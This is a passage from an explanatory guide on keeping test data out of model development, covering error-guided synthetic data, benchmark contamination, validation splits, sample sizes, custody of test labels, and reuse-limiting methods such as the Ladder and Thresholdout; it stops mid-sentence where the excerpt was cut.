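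Singla and colleagues used images from the rebuilt test set that had given Recht and colleagues a reassuring result. When mistakes on these images determined which photos went into the training data, more than half of the benefit from targeting did not carry over to other mistakes. The two findings are compatible because Recht and colleagues studied the effect of choosing among models, while Singla and colleagues studied the effect of choosing training data.

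The clinic's test set is also smaller than the benchmarks', at a fiftieth the size of ImageNet's. With so few examples, even feedback from total scores can seriously distort the results.

### Reworded questions and language models

The most useful comparison for a language model is between its scores on a public benchmark and its scores on new questions of the same kind that it can't have seen. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) explains the logic of building such a question set after the benchmark's release. Researchers first have to show that the old and new questions could have come from the same source. If the model then does worse on the new questions by more than chance allows, exposure to the public ones must explain the difference.

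The paper's basic bound on chance differences adds the 99.5% confidence margins of the two scores. With 1,000 questions in each set and accuracy near 80%, the bound is about 7 points, so a 5-point drop on fresh questions would not establish inflation by this standard. A less cautious calculation gives a margin of about 4.6 points. The rebuilt ImageNet set shows why the first step is necessary, since a difference in difficulty can look exactly like inflation.

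Two studies from 2025 reworded existing questions, which takes less work than writing new ones. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reworded school science questions from the ARC benchmark and found that two small language models answered fewer correctly. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a broader comparison in which only a small fraction of models kept a stable score and very few improved. Results were slightly more stable on newer benchmarks, which would make sense if models had seen less of them in training, but the correlation was only 0.28.

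These drops are hard to interpret. A model may have memorised the original wording, or it may be sensitive to phrasing, which would lower its score on reworded questions even if it had never seen the originals. A reworded question also has the same answer as the original, so a model that memorised the answer may still get it right, and the leakage would go undetected. Neither study compared public questions with fresh ones.

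Spiesberger and colleagues provide better evidence on new training data because they controlled what the models trained on. They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or altered versions of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. The half left out of training stands in for fresh questions of the same kind. The table shows their results alongside those from the Flickr experiment.

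| Experiment | Gain on the items behind the new data | Gain on other items | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story-based reasoning (MuSR), rewritten questions | 19.8 points | 20.2 points | About 100% |
| Python problems (MBPP), altered versions | 8.7 | 7.2 | 83% |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), exact copies | 11.5 | 6.5 | 57% |
| Photos similar to mistakes, compared with random photos | 19.5 | 9.5 | 48% |
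| Python problems (MBPP), exact copies | 16.6 | 2.4 | 14% |

The Python rows show the danger of copying most clearly. Training on exact copies of test questions raised scores on those questions more than training on altered versions did, but most of the gain from exact copies was memorisation. Most of the smaller gain from altered versions carried over to other questions. The exact percentages are uncertain because each half had only about 210 questions. The logic-puzzle row is also doubtful, because Olmo 3 had trained on about half of that benchmark before the experiment.

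The researchers also tested a smaller dose, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four rewritten versions of each of 125 story questions. Compared with models trained only on ordinary examples, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models gained 13 to 17 points on those 125 questions and 10 to 11 points on the other half of the story questions. The gain on the 125 questions therefore overstates the gain on new questions of the same kind by roughly 3 to 6 points. Some of Olmo 3's gain on the other half came from the comparison model getting worse late in training.

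Spiesberger and colleagues describe this dose as realistic, but that is questionable. They found no rewritten story questions in Olmo 3's training data, so they borrowed a rate from the Python benchmark, whose short, common exercises are much more likely to turn up by accident. Their experiments also left out choosing seeds from the model's errors, the step that matters most at the clinic. They picked half of each benchmark without regard to which questions the model had got wrong, so the results show what happens after the seeds are chosen but don't measure the bias from choosing errors.

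### How many papers leakage has affected

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan keep a running survey of published research with leakage. According to Roth, it covered 294 papers in 17 fields in 2023, and 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. These counts include only known cases and depend on how many papers people have checked and how carefully, so they don't measure what share of research is affected.

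The survey probably misses most error-guided leakage. As Roth describes them, its categories cover faulty preprocessing, illegitimate input columns, overlap between training and test data, and mistakes with time order. A checker can often find these problems in the code or the data, which isn't true of training examples written from memory of test errors.

Papers on testing deep-learning models do describe a closely related practice. Ghamizi and colleagues looked for it in 30 such papers from leading software-engineering venues. Nine retrained a model on what the tests had found, and seven of those scored the new model on the same seeds that had produced its training data. The other two kept part of the test set separate.

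## Studying errors and creating data without touching the test set

A developer can read a model's mistakes, write training data to fix them and still report a fair score, as long as the mistakes come from data that isn't used to compute that score. This separation is easy to arrange at the start of a project but hard later, because errors the developer has already read can still influence the training data they write.

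### The procedure in order

1. Group related records and remove accidental duplicates. All messages from one patient go into the same set, and so do all replies in one thread. Otherwise the test will include people whose phrasing the model has already learned. If an export error has put a message in the file twice, delete one copy. If patients really do send near-identical messages, keep them together in one group, because deleting them would make the data less like the clinic's inbox.

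2. Split the groups into training, validation and test sets before doing anything else. Rescaling, choosing input columns and creating synthetic examples come afterwards and use only the training set. Synthetic examples made before the split may be near-copies of test examples. If the model's job is to handle future messages, the latest ones should go into the test set, so that the model doesn't learn from messages sent after the ones it has to classify.

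3. Seal the test set. Until the end, nobody reads it, plots it or scores a model on it. This stops test errors from steering the training data and test scores from deciding which model wins.

4. Divide the validation groups at random into an inspection set and a score-only set. Developers may read every example in the inspection set, but they see only total scores from the score-only set. This gives them a validation score that isn't based on the examples they have read.

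5. Read errors only in the inspection set. The same limit applies to any colleague, chatbot or AI agent that helps with the analysis. Keep a note of each pattern and the examples that suggested it, so that someone can later trace why a batch of training data exists.

6. Take seed examples only from the training set. The developer uses inspection errors to decide what kind of message is missing, then finds training messages of that kind for a language model to imitate. Imitating inspection messages wouldn't bias the sealed test. But the model would soon do well on the inspection set because of near-copies, and that set would stop being a useful source of errors.

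7. Check the new training examples against every held-out set, including the sealed one. This catches test messages that have come back through a language model or a colleague. A script can make the comparison without showing anyone the test messages. When it finds a match, it should delete the new training example, leave the test set alone and report only the number of deletions, since a list of them would show roughly what the test set contains. Reworded copies will often get through, so the check is no substitute for the earlier steps.

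8. Choose between versions on the score-only set. This keeps the choice of model away from the test set. The winner's score will tend to be slightly too high, which does little harm if nobody reports it as the final result.

9. Freeze the model, decide which scores to report and open the test set once. If the team decided after seeing the results, it could pick whichever measure happened to look best. The team can study the test errors afterwards, but it will then need new messages for the next test.

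### Reading one validation set and only scoring the other

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft book, Andrew Ng (2018) recommends the split in step 4. He divides the validation set, which he calls the "dev set" (development set), into an "Eyeball" part that developers examine and a "Blackbox" part that they use only for automatic scoring. In his example, a classifier gets 20% of 5,000 validation images wrong. That is about 1,000 mistakes, which would take a long time to examine. Ng would put a random 500 images in the Eyeball set, where he would expect about 100 mistakes, and leave the other 4,500 in the Blackbox set.

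He goes through the mistakes with a spreadsheet that has a row for each image and a column for each suspected cause. Each column total shows the most that fixing that cause could achieve. If 8% of a cat detector's mistakes are pictures of dogs, solving the dog problem completely will remove at most 8% of the mistakes. The clinic's developer could count apologetic messages in the same way before writing 300 new ones.

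The two sets also help to detect overfitting. Both are random samples from the same pool, so a model should score about the same on each before anyone reads an error. Training data that fix a general weakness should raise both scores by similar amounts, but data that suit only the examples someone has read will raise the Eyeball score more. Ng therefore treats much faster improvement on that set as a sign that developers have overfitted it.

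Suppose a classifier scores 80% on both the inspection set and the score-only set. After a round of new data, it scores 90% on the inspection set and 84% on the score-only set. The apparent gain is 10 points and the true gain is about 4, so in the earlier model of error-guided data, c, the share of fresh errors that resemble the inspected ones, is about 0.4. A team that keeps both sets can estimate c each time it adds data, without sorting its errors into types.

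If retraining switches 10% of predictions between right and wrong, the gain on 500 examples has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the gain on 4,500 has a standard error of about 0.5. The difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 1.5, so a difference of less than three points could easily be chance. A six-point difference is much harder to explain by chance.

A narrow gap doesn't prove that the score-only result is right, either. Each time the team picks the version with the best score-only result, it inflates that score slightly. Both validation scores can be too high by similar amounts, which is one reason to keep a sealed test set as well.

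When developers have overfit the inspection set, Ng suggests discarding it and replacing it with newly labelled data or some examples from the Blackbox set. Examples should not move back to the Blackbox set, because once a developer has read them, they can no longer be used only for scoring. They can still be added to the training set.

Reading errors also turns up wrong labels. Ng recommends checking the labels of correct predictions as well as mistakes, and correcting the test labels in the same way. He says people rarely check the correct predictions, because at 98% accuracy on 1,000 examples there are 980 of them and only 20 mistakes. Checking only the mistakes biases the score, which he accepts in product development but not in a research paper or wherever else someone needs an unbiased score. For a sealed set, the annotators who check the labels should have no access to the model's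 predictions and should not write its training data.

### How many examples each set needs

For the test set, a team can start from the margin of error it is willing to accept and work backwards. For a 95% interval with a margin of m either way:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

At 80% accuracy and a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.02², or about 1,540 examples. A 5-point margin requires about 250 examples, and a 1-point margin about 6,150. If the messages come in groups, such as several from each patient, the team needs more messages.

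When the claim is about one class, n counts only that class's examples. With 45 examples and 20% recall, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.16/45), or about 12 points, so the interval runs from roughly 8% to 32%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would again take about 1,540 examples, all from that class. If 5% of a clinic's messages are urgent, a random sample would need about 30,800 messages to include that many urgent ones. The clinic could instead collect extra urgent messages for the test set, as long as it gives them less weight when calculating overall accuracy.

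Comparing two classifiers on the same test messages takes fewer examples, because the difference depends only on the messages that exactly one of them gets right. If those make up 10% of a 1,540-message test set, the margin on the difference is about 1.6 points. A team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points would need almost 2,000 messages. Lones mentions McNemar's test, which uses the two classifiers' outputs on each example, so the team has to save the individual predictions as well as the totals.

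The inspection set needs to be large enough to contain a useful number of mistakes. Ng's rules of thumb are that about 20 mistakes give a rough sense of the main problems, 50 a good sense and 100 a very good one. A classifier that is wrong 20% of the time makes 100 mistakes on 500 examples. At a 5% error rate, it takes 2,000 examples to find as many, so a better classifier needs a larger inspection set.

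For the score-only set, Ng suggests 1,000 to 10,000 examples and considers even 100 useful. If exactly one of two versions is right on 10% of 1,000 messages, a difference in accuracy of less than about 2 points could be chance. If there isn't enough data for both validation sets, Ng would use all the validation data for inspection and accept a greater risk of overfitting. That seems reasonable for building a model, as long as the team doesn't shrink or drop the sealed test set as well.

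### Redesigning the ticket experiment

The reviewers of iGAiVA wanted the support-ticket developers to study errors in one set of messages and measure the improvement on another. The 39,100 messages are enough for both sets. The table shows one possible split, where T11 to T15 are the small classes.

| Set | All messages | Five smallest classes | T13, aid for Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 60% | 23,460 | 1,389 | 108 |
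| Inspection, 10% | 3,910 | 232 | 18 |
| Score-only, 10% | 3,910 | 232 | 18 |
| Sealed test, 20% | 7,820 | 463 | 36 |

Before splitting the data, the developers would group replies, forwarded tickets and messages generated from the same template. They would fit the word features and the 20 plotting dimensions on the training messages alone, then apply them to the other sets.

At the original recall, the 18 inspection messages from T13 would contain about 15 errors, which isn't many to plot. The developers could find more in the training set. They would divide it into five parts, train a classifier on four, record its mistakes on the fifth, and repeat until every part had been left out once. Each training message would then have a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. The 108 training messages from T13 should give around 90 mistakes, and the developers could read all of them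 and even use them as seeds. The plots could stay almost the same, except that the red dots would now show training messages.

The experiment would compare three kinds of classifier: one trained without synthetic messages, one with messages written from guided seeds, and one with messages written from random seeds. The guided and random versions would use the same number of seeds from the same class. The same language model would write the same number of messages for each, using the same prompt and settings, and the developers would apply the same filters. Any difference between the guided and random versions should then come from the choice of seeds.

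Matching the size of the original guided set for T13 would take 105 seeds, but the new training set has only 108 messages from T13, so the guided and random versions would use nearly the same seeds. With 40 seeds each, they would share about 15 by chance, so using the plots could still make a difference.

Each version also needs repeated training runs. Lones points out that many models are unstable, so their scores can vary a lot between runs or after small changes to the training data. In the original study, the classifiers that Jin and colleagues trained with random seeds landed up to 0.3 points above or below the original overall recall, so a single run can't establish an advantage of that size. Ten runs of each version, with new synthetic messages and a new training seed for each run, would give a much better estimate. Ideally, several developers would choose guided seeds independently,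 since otherwise all ten guided runs would depend on one person's reading of the plots.

The developers would make all other decisions using the score-only set. They could then add both validation sets to the training data for all three versions and retrain, to recover some of the training data lost to the new split. They would then score all 30 classifiers on the sealed test set in one batch and report the average for each version. This still counts as opening the test set once, because every classifier is final before anyone sees a score and nobody picks the best run.

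Comparing guided seeds against using no synthetic messages would show whether the whole method helps. Comparing them against random seeds would show whether the plots add anything, which the original runs couldn't establish.

### What to do about a class with 180 messages

Even this design can't measure T13 well. With only 36 sealed T13 messages, the margin of error is about 13 points at 20% recall. The repeated runs average out random variation in training and in the synthetic messages, but not in the choice of test messages, because all 30 classifiers are tested on the same 36.

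The team could pool the small classes. Together, T11 to T15 have 463 sealed messages, enough for a margin of error of less than 5 points on their combined recall. The team should choose the classes by size, before seeing any results, because choosing those with the lowest recall would bring back regression to the mean. A pooled result can show that the method helps small classes in general, but not that it helps T13, the class about Ukraine. A third of the pooled messages come from T14, so a large gain there could hide a loss in T13.

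Inetum could answer the question about T13 directly by testing on later tickets, but this would be slow. Measuring 20% recall to within 5 points takes about 250 T13 tickets. If T13 made up the same share of new tickets as of the original data, Inetum would have to label more than 53,000 to find that many. That share might rise or fall sharply, though, because the class depends on events.

To find out with less labeling which of two frozen classifiers catches more of these requests, specialists can check only the new tickets that exactly one classifier assigns to T13, without knowing which one it was. Tickets that both or neither assign to T13 don't affect the difference. This method can't measure recall, because nobody counts the requests that both classifiers miss. It also doesn't show which classifier is better overall. A classifier that assigns more tickets to T13 will probably catch more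 real requests but also take more tickets from other classes, so the specialists should count false alarms too.

### Nested cross-validation, and why people can't easily do it

Cross-validation gets more out of a small data set by using every example as test data. The developers would divide the 39,100 messages into five folds of 7,820. In each of five rounds, they would train a classifier on four folds and test it on the remaining one, so that every message is tested once, including all 180 from T13. At 20% recall, the margin on that class's recall would be about 6 points instead of 13. This figure is approximate because the five classifiers share much of their training data and their results aren't fully independent.

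This works only if the developers make every development decision within a round. If they plotted errors from all 39,100 messages, wrote synthetic data and then ran cross-validation, that data would reflect the test labels in every fold. Lones gives the same warning about choosing input columns. In nested cross-validation, each round splits its four development folds again. The developers find errors, choose seeds, generate messages and pick a version using only those four folds, then score the result on the fifth. They start from scratch in the next round.

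The result estimates how well the procedure works on average, not how well one finished classifier works, since each round produces a different classifier. Lones draws the same distinction and recommends keeping some data aside to evaluate the final model if there is enough. Here, later tickets could be used for that evaluation.

A developer remembers errors from earlier rounds, even if the program starts each round from scratch. Suppose an eighth of the development messages serve as the inspection set in each round. In round one, the developer reads errors from folds two to five. In round two, fold two becomes the test data, and the developer may already have read an eighth of it. By round five, about 41% of the test fold will have appeared in an earlier inspection set. Even if the developer sincerely tries to forget the apologetic patients from round one, they will probably notice them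 more quickly in round two.

An automated method such as AutoGeTS, the follow-up system that chose seeds without a person, is much easier to test this way. Each round must start without any prompts, synthetic messages or intermediate results saved from the previous one. An AI agent that keeps notes between rounds has the same problem as the developer. So does a program that its designer tuned by trying it on all 39,100 messages, because its settings reflect what the designer learned from them. The team should design the program on other data and freeze it before the first round.

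For a method that relies on human judgment, the team could assign a different developer to each fold and keep them from discussing what they find. That takes five developers, but it would also show how much the results depend on who reads the plots. A smaller team is probably better off with a single sealed test set.

### Methods that get their errors elsewhere

Some published methods don't need an inspection set, because they find errors in generated data, in the training set or in a benchmark that they don't use for the final score.

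The car-detection study in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* used generated images to find the detector's mistakes. A program pasted pictures of cars onto road backgrounds, so every car's position was known, and ran the detector on the resulting images until it had collected enough mistakes for both the training data and the new test sets. It also recorded each image's background, car models and brightness. In one analysis, these records showed that the detector missed white cars driving away on forest roads. When the program used such patterns to choose what to generate next, it found 329 mistakes in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 when it chose at random.

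On one of the new test sets, the detector's average precision (the share of its detections that were correct) rose from 62% to 76%. But the original detector had done badly on every picture in that set, so almost any retraining was likely to help. Retraining with the same number of cropped, flipped or blurred training pictures raised precision to 69%, about half the gain. The method also needs a generator that can supply the correct label for each picture it makes, and the study tested it only on artificial pictures.

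Many language-model methods look for errors in the training set. In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. They flagged a problem as a weakness if the model's accuracy on it stayed below 50% in every pass through the data and was falling. They then used another model to combine the concepts behind these failures into new problems, and added 40,000 of them to the training set. None of the failures came from the eight benchmarks they used to measure the gain.

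A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 56.7%, compared with 46.7% for a model trained for the same number of steps on the original problems alone. Part of that difference is noise from two short competition exams, for which the average counts only one attempt. On the 2024 exam, the gain was 16.7 points on one attempt but 3.8 points when averaged over 32 attempts. Using the 32-attempt averages for both exams reduces the overall gain from 10 points to about 8.3, which is still large.

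Liang and colleagues also compared adding 40,000 existing problems that resembled the model's failures with adding 40,000 chosen at random from the same collection. The targeted problems produced better results. But a clean split doesn't guarantee broad ability, and they acknowledge that the starting data for their larger models was already tailored to the competition exams.

At least three papers from 2026 take their errors from training data too:

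- *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) has a model attempt problems from two existing training sets, compares its code with the correct formulations and builds new problems around the mistakes.
- *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimates which skills a model lacks from its right and wrong answers on the current training set, then requests new instructions that target them.
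- *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that reads text in images. Its developers look for training images on which several other models agree but their own gives varying answers. They check the suspected errors against verified labels, then generate variations on the confirmed ones.

This works less well for models that memorise. An unrestricted decision tree may make no mistakes on its training data, so its developers would have to hold out one part of the training set at a time, as in the redesigned ticket experiment.

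In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for model errors on PRBench, a set of finance and legal questions. They graded models against 20,443 PRBench criteria and grouped the criteria by the ability each one tests. They targeted an ability only if more than 30 criteria covered it, which makes a few unlucky answers less likely to determine the target. The prompts for new training data included PRBench examples, which was acceptable because the final scores came from 13 other benchmarks.

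With about 1,000 training examples for each method, *CRAFT* had the best average for all four models in finance and for three of the four in law. The comparison included randomly chosen seeds. The repeated runs used the same trained model, so they show how much scores vary between sets of answers, but not how much scores would change if Gupta and colleagues trained the model again. Some of the smaller leads could therefore be luck in training.

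*IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for industrial purchasing, reports a much weaker advantage for targeting. Its developers wrote questions from facts in their source documents, had the model answer each one eight times, and used another model to write correct answers where the first had failed. They compared training on 25,000 of these targeted questions with training on 25,000 sampled uniformly, keeping the total amount of training text the same. The targeted version scored only 0.0113 higher, with a win rate of 51.6%. Without the uniform sample, any gain from adding 25,000 questions could have been mistaken for a benefit of targeting.

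## Keeping test labels out of reach and limiting repeated scoring

A clean experimental design fails if developers can open the sealed test set whenever they like. Developers who do this usually don't mean to cheat. They open the file to check a column name, or rerun the scoring script after a small fix, and a month later nobody remembers. A team therefore has to decide who can read the test labels and how often anyone can get a score based on them.

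### Who holds the labels

The test data should be in the hands of someone who doesn't build the model. At the clinic, that might be a data manager. The developer hands over a frozen classifier, the data manager runs it on the test messages, and the developer gets back an accuracy figure and a few other totals. Four rules make this work:

1. Store the test data where the developers' accounts can't open it. This applies to the messages as well as the labels, because anyone who reads that a patient's chest has felt tight since breakfast can supply the label themselves.

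2. Log every access, including failed runs and results that nobody reports. The best of 20 scores looks exactly like a single score if the other 19 have disappeared.

3. Write the analysis plan before opening the data. It should name the classifier, the measures, any messages to leave out and the gain that would count as an improvement. Otherwise, a team with a disappointing result can easily find reasons to drop the "ambiguous" messages.

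4. Return totals only, for groups named in the plan. If the scorer reports recall for each patient, a patient with one urgent message reveals whether the classifier got that message right. Overlapping groups can have the same effect, since subtracting one total from another may leave a single message.

A developer working alone can't hide test labels from themselves, but they can make sure none exist while they build the classifier. They can leave the test messages unread and unlabelled until the classifier is frozen, then ask a nurse to label them.

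The Food and Drug Administration, the US medical regulator, has published an unusually concrete version of these rules. In *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), the FDA covers software that marks possible abnormalities on medical scans. It discourages companies from testing repeatedly on the same cases, because they may tune the software to those cases without meaning to. It also accepts that medical cases are hard to get, so it recommends controls for companies that want to reuse some:

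- A "firewall" separates the assessment team from the developers, who see only summary results.
- A log records who accessed the data, the test conditions and the summary results.
- Each case has a small, fixed limit on how many times the company can use it.
- The company draws each test set at random from a larger database that keeps growing.
- It retires cases from outdated equipment or scanning methods.

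The random draw limits how much a developer can learn about one test from the previous one. If the database holds 5,000 cases and each test uses 1,000, two tests will share 200 cases on average. Even a developer who had learned every answer in the first test would know only about a fifth of the answers in the second.

### Competitions and private benchmarks

In the Kaggle competitions that Blum and Hardt describe, contestants can download the test inputs but not the labels. Kaggle also limits how often contestants can submit and how precisely it reports their scores.

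Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, but this hid nothing, because with 4,000 labels one more correct answer changes the score by 0.00025. Much coarser rounding wouldn't be enough either. Blum and Hardt prove that combining random guesses can still inflate a score rounded to the nearest 1/√n, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 examples. Limiting the number of submissions helps more, because it reduces k in the theory of adaptive reuse.

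Contestants who have the test inputs can also label them by hand, so some competitions collect programs instead of answers. In ARC Prize 2025, a Kaggle contest based on visual puzzles, contestants submitted code that ran on hidden puzzles without internet access.

Commercial language models are harder to test privately because they run on their owners' servers, so anyone scoring one has to send the questions there. ARC Prize uses a separate set of puzzles for this, which it calls "semi-private". The company being tested receives the puzzles without the answers, but its staff or its models may be able to solve them.

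It also matters who paid for the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI does not publish most of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In January 2025, it acknowledged that OpenAI, which had funded the work, had access to most of the problems and solutions. The two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on them, and Epoch AI arranged a smaller holdout whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. An agreement not to train on the problems doesn't stop staff from reading them and using them to decide what other training data to buy.

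| | Small team | Hosted competition | Private benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the labels | A colleague outside development | The organiser | The benchmark's operator, and sometimes its funder |
| What developers hand over | A frozen model | Predictions or code | A model, or access to one |
| What they get back | Totals named in the plan | A score per submission | Usually a published score |
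| Main weakness | Informal access between colleagues | Many submissions, often with test inputs in hand | The model's owner may receive the questions |

A small team has the advantage that it can score once and stop, whereas a competition or benchmark has to keep scoring new entrants.

### Encryption and marker strings in public files

Benchmark creators who publish their test sets often try to keep them out of training data. GPQA's science questions, for example, come in a password-protected archive, and the password is public. A web crawler that collects the archive gets unreadable data, so the questions are less likely to enter a training set by accident. Anyone who wants to read them can still do so in seconds, and the protection is lost once somebody posts an unlocked copy.

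Keeping the password secret would protect the questions better, but outsiders then couldn't score their own models, and the creators would have to host the test.

A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random code placed in each benchmark file. Language-model developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. This works only if they run the search, and only on copies that still have the code. A blog post that quotes ten questions, or a reworded version of the questions, probably won't include it.

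Neither method prevents steering. The clinic's developer could encrypt the test file and put a marker in every message, but still read the error list and write the same 300 apologetic messages.

### The Ladder: reporting only clear improvements

Developers may consult the score-only set dozens of times, and the Ladder limits what they can learn each time. The sealed test set needs no rule for repeated scoring.

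Blum and Hardt's rule compares each new version with the best score shown so far. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the scorer rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and shows it. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again. With a margin of one percentage point, a short sequence might go like this:

| Submission | Actual score | Score it had to exceed | Score shown |
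|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | None | 80% |
| 2 | 80.9% | 81% | 80% |
| 3 | 79.1% | 81% | 80% |
| 4 | 81.4% | 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 82% | 81% |
| 6 | 82.6% | 82% | 83% |

The scorer shows 80% for both the second and third versions, so the developer can't tell that the second did slightly better than the first and the third did worse. Differences of that size are often luck, and hiding them keeps the developer from building on them. Starting from 80%, the shown score can rise at most 20 times, however many versions the developer submits.

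The drawback is that the scorer also hides small real improvements. If the fifth version is truly half a point better than the fourth, the developer won't see the gain and may discard the better version. Small gains can still add up to a visible one, because the scorer compares each new score with the last one shown. But the developer has to choose which versions to build on without the scorer's help, and never learns how much worse a bad version was. Rounding can also make the shown score slightly too high, as in the last row.

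The mathematical guarantee needs far more data than most teams have. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the argument in Blum and Hardt's proof limits the Ladder's error only to about 30 points for 20 submissions, even with the best choice of margin, which is no better than the 26 points calculated earlier for 20 ordinary scores. Guaranteeing an error below 5 points for 20 submissions would take a few hundred thousand examples. The Ladder's advantage appears with heavy use, because its bound rises only to about 36 points for 2,000 submissions, while the same calculation for ordinary scores exceeds 100.

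The Ladder does much better in simulations than its guarantee suggests. Blum and Hardt adapted the random-guess attack to a version of the Ladder, and the attack inflated the score only about as much as the luckiest single guess would. Each time a guess sets a new record, the next record becomes harder to reach, so the attacker gets only a few useful answers.

They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition with 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle. In the top ten, two submissions swapped places on the private leaderboard and three changed places on the public one. The replay shows that the Ladder did little harm there, but it couldn't show much benefit because the contestants had overfitted very little.

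That replay used a version of the method that calculates the required margin from the data. A new classifier's gain over the previous best must exceed one standard error of the difference, estimated from the examples on which the two differ. If exactly one of the two is right on 100 of 1,000 messages, the new one's lead must exceed about 10 messages, or one percentage point. Blum and Hardt put this at roughly the 0.15 significance level, so an equally good classifier would pass about one time in seven. They describe the test as mainly heuristic, since it ignores the number of attempts and the developer's use of earlier results.

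Several people with separate Ladders can pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If one participant held ten accounts, the test set would have to be ten times as large to give the same protection. A company should therefore give the whole project one Ladder, since colleagues will talk to each other.

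A small team can follow the rule without special software. The data manager records the best score so far and replies "no clear improvement" unless a new version beats it by the agreed margin.

### Thresholdout: comparing two scores and adding noise

Thresholdout, the protective scoring method from Dwork and colleagues, starts from a different observation. If a classifier scores about the same on the training set and on held-out data, the developer doesn't need to see the held-out score. The steps are:

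1. Calculate the classifier's score on both sets.
2. Compare the difference between them with a threshold, after adding a small amount of random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, return the training score.
4. If it is above, return the held-out score with fresh noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. A classifier scores 83% on the training set and 81% on the held-out set. The gap is only 2 points, so the developer sees the training score, 83%. Another classifier scores 95% on the training set and 82% on the held-out set. The gap is 13 points, so the developer might see 82.7% and loses one unit of budget.

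The noise limits how much any single held-out example can affect the reply. Without it, a developer could still recover labels by changing one prediction at a time.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. An analyst picked the 500 variables that seemed most related to the labels, kept only those related in the same direction in both sets, and combined them into a classifier. No classifier could be right more than half the time, yet the ordinary held-out score was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported score was within 4 points of the true accuracy, as expected. In a second experiment, where 20 variables really were related to the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

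The reply can be wrong by about the size of the threshold even when nothing has gone wrong, so a 4-point threshold is no use for judging a 2-point gain. Flexible models can also use up the budget quickly. A decision tree, for example, may score 100% on its own training data, and then nearly every question exceeds the threshold.

A team could avoid the second problem because, as Dwork and colleagues note, the first score can come from any other estimate instead of the training set. The team could use the score on the inspection set, which developers read anyway, and check it against the score-only set. In the earlier example, where new data raised the inspection score to 90% and the score-only result to 84%, a 4-point threshold would have exposed the 6-point gap.

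Thresholdout's guarantee requires even more data than the Ladder's. For 20 questions, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, the published theorem requires about 4.5 million held-out examples, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments and say that the values in the proof "are not intended for direct application". Thresholdout is a sensible precaution for the clinic, but it provides no useful guarantee there.

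### Saying only "approved" or "not approved"

A scorer can reveal even less by reporting only whether it approves an update. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach for a company that keeps updating a medical algorithm. The method is meant for the smaller data sets common in medicine, since earlier methods with guarantees needed "immensely large datasets".

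As with ordinary scores, a guarantee has to cover every update the developer might have built in response to earlier answers. Yes-or-no answers limit these to 1,023 possible updates over ten rounds. The simplest safe approach is to divide a 5% chance of any wrong approval equally among them.

That makes the test very strict. Suppose one classifier is right and the other wrong on 100 of 1,000 messages. A single test would require the new classifier to gain about 1.6 percentage points over the old one. The shared version requires about 3.9, so many worthwhile updates would fail.

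Feng and colleagues recover some of the lost sensitivity by passing an approved update's share of the 5% to later updates. They also adjust for the similarity between successive versions, which tend to make the same mistakes. In their experiments, these methods kept wrong approvals under control and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

Reporting only whether an update is approved suits a clinic deciding whether to install it. It is a poor guide for someone still working out what to build, because "not approved" doesn't show whether the update failed by one message or a hundred.

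### Why showing the errors defeats these rules

All of these guarantees assume that the developer learns about the held-out data only from the scorer's replies. A list of individual errors gives the developer information outside those replies, and limiting what later scores reveal can't remove that information.

Suppose the clinic's developer reads the errors on the score-only set and writes training messages similar to the ones the classifier got wrong. The new classifier scores 90% on that set but would score 83% on fresh messages. The Ladder shows 90% because the gain is well above the margin.

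Thresholdout may do worse. If the classifier also scores about 90% on its training data, the two scores agree, so the scorer returns 90% and uses none of the budget. The developer takes this as evidence that there is no overfitting. Comparing the scores reveals overfitting only when the developer's choices can fit one set without fitting the other.

The same applies to a colleague who has seen the errors and describes them in conversation. A team needs the custody rules in place before it uses either method.

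### Code that refuses a second final test

Most machine-learning software uses the same function to compute validation scores and final test scores, and doesn't limit how often it can be run. In *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, Roth (2026) proposes eight operations that build in a distinction between the two kinds of score, with versions for Python and R.

The "split" operation divides the data into training, validation and test sets, and records a fingerprint of each set's contents. Developers can call "fit" to train a model and "evaluate" to score it on validation data as often as they want. The "evaluate" operation rejects test data, which only "assess" accepts. After one call to "assess", the software marks that test set as used, and a second call on it produces an error, even for a different model.

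Roth describes this rule as the zero-reuse limit of Dwork and colleagues' approach. It permits only one query, whereas Thresholdout permits many and controls what the answers reveal. The software also counts how many times a team scores against the validation set, without limiting the number, so a reviewer can see how heavily the team has relied on it.

It is a good safeguard against carelessness, but Roth acknowledges several ways past it:

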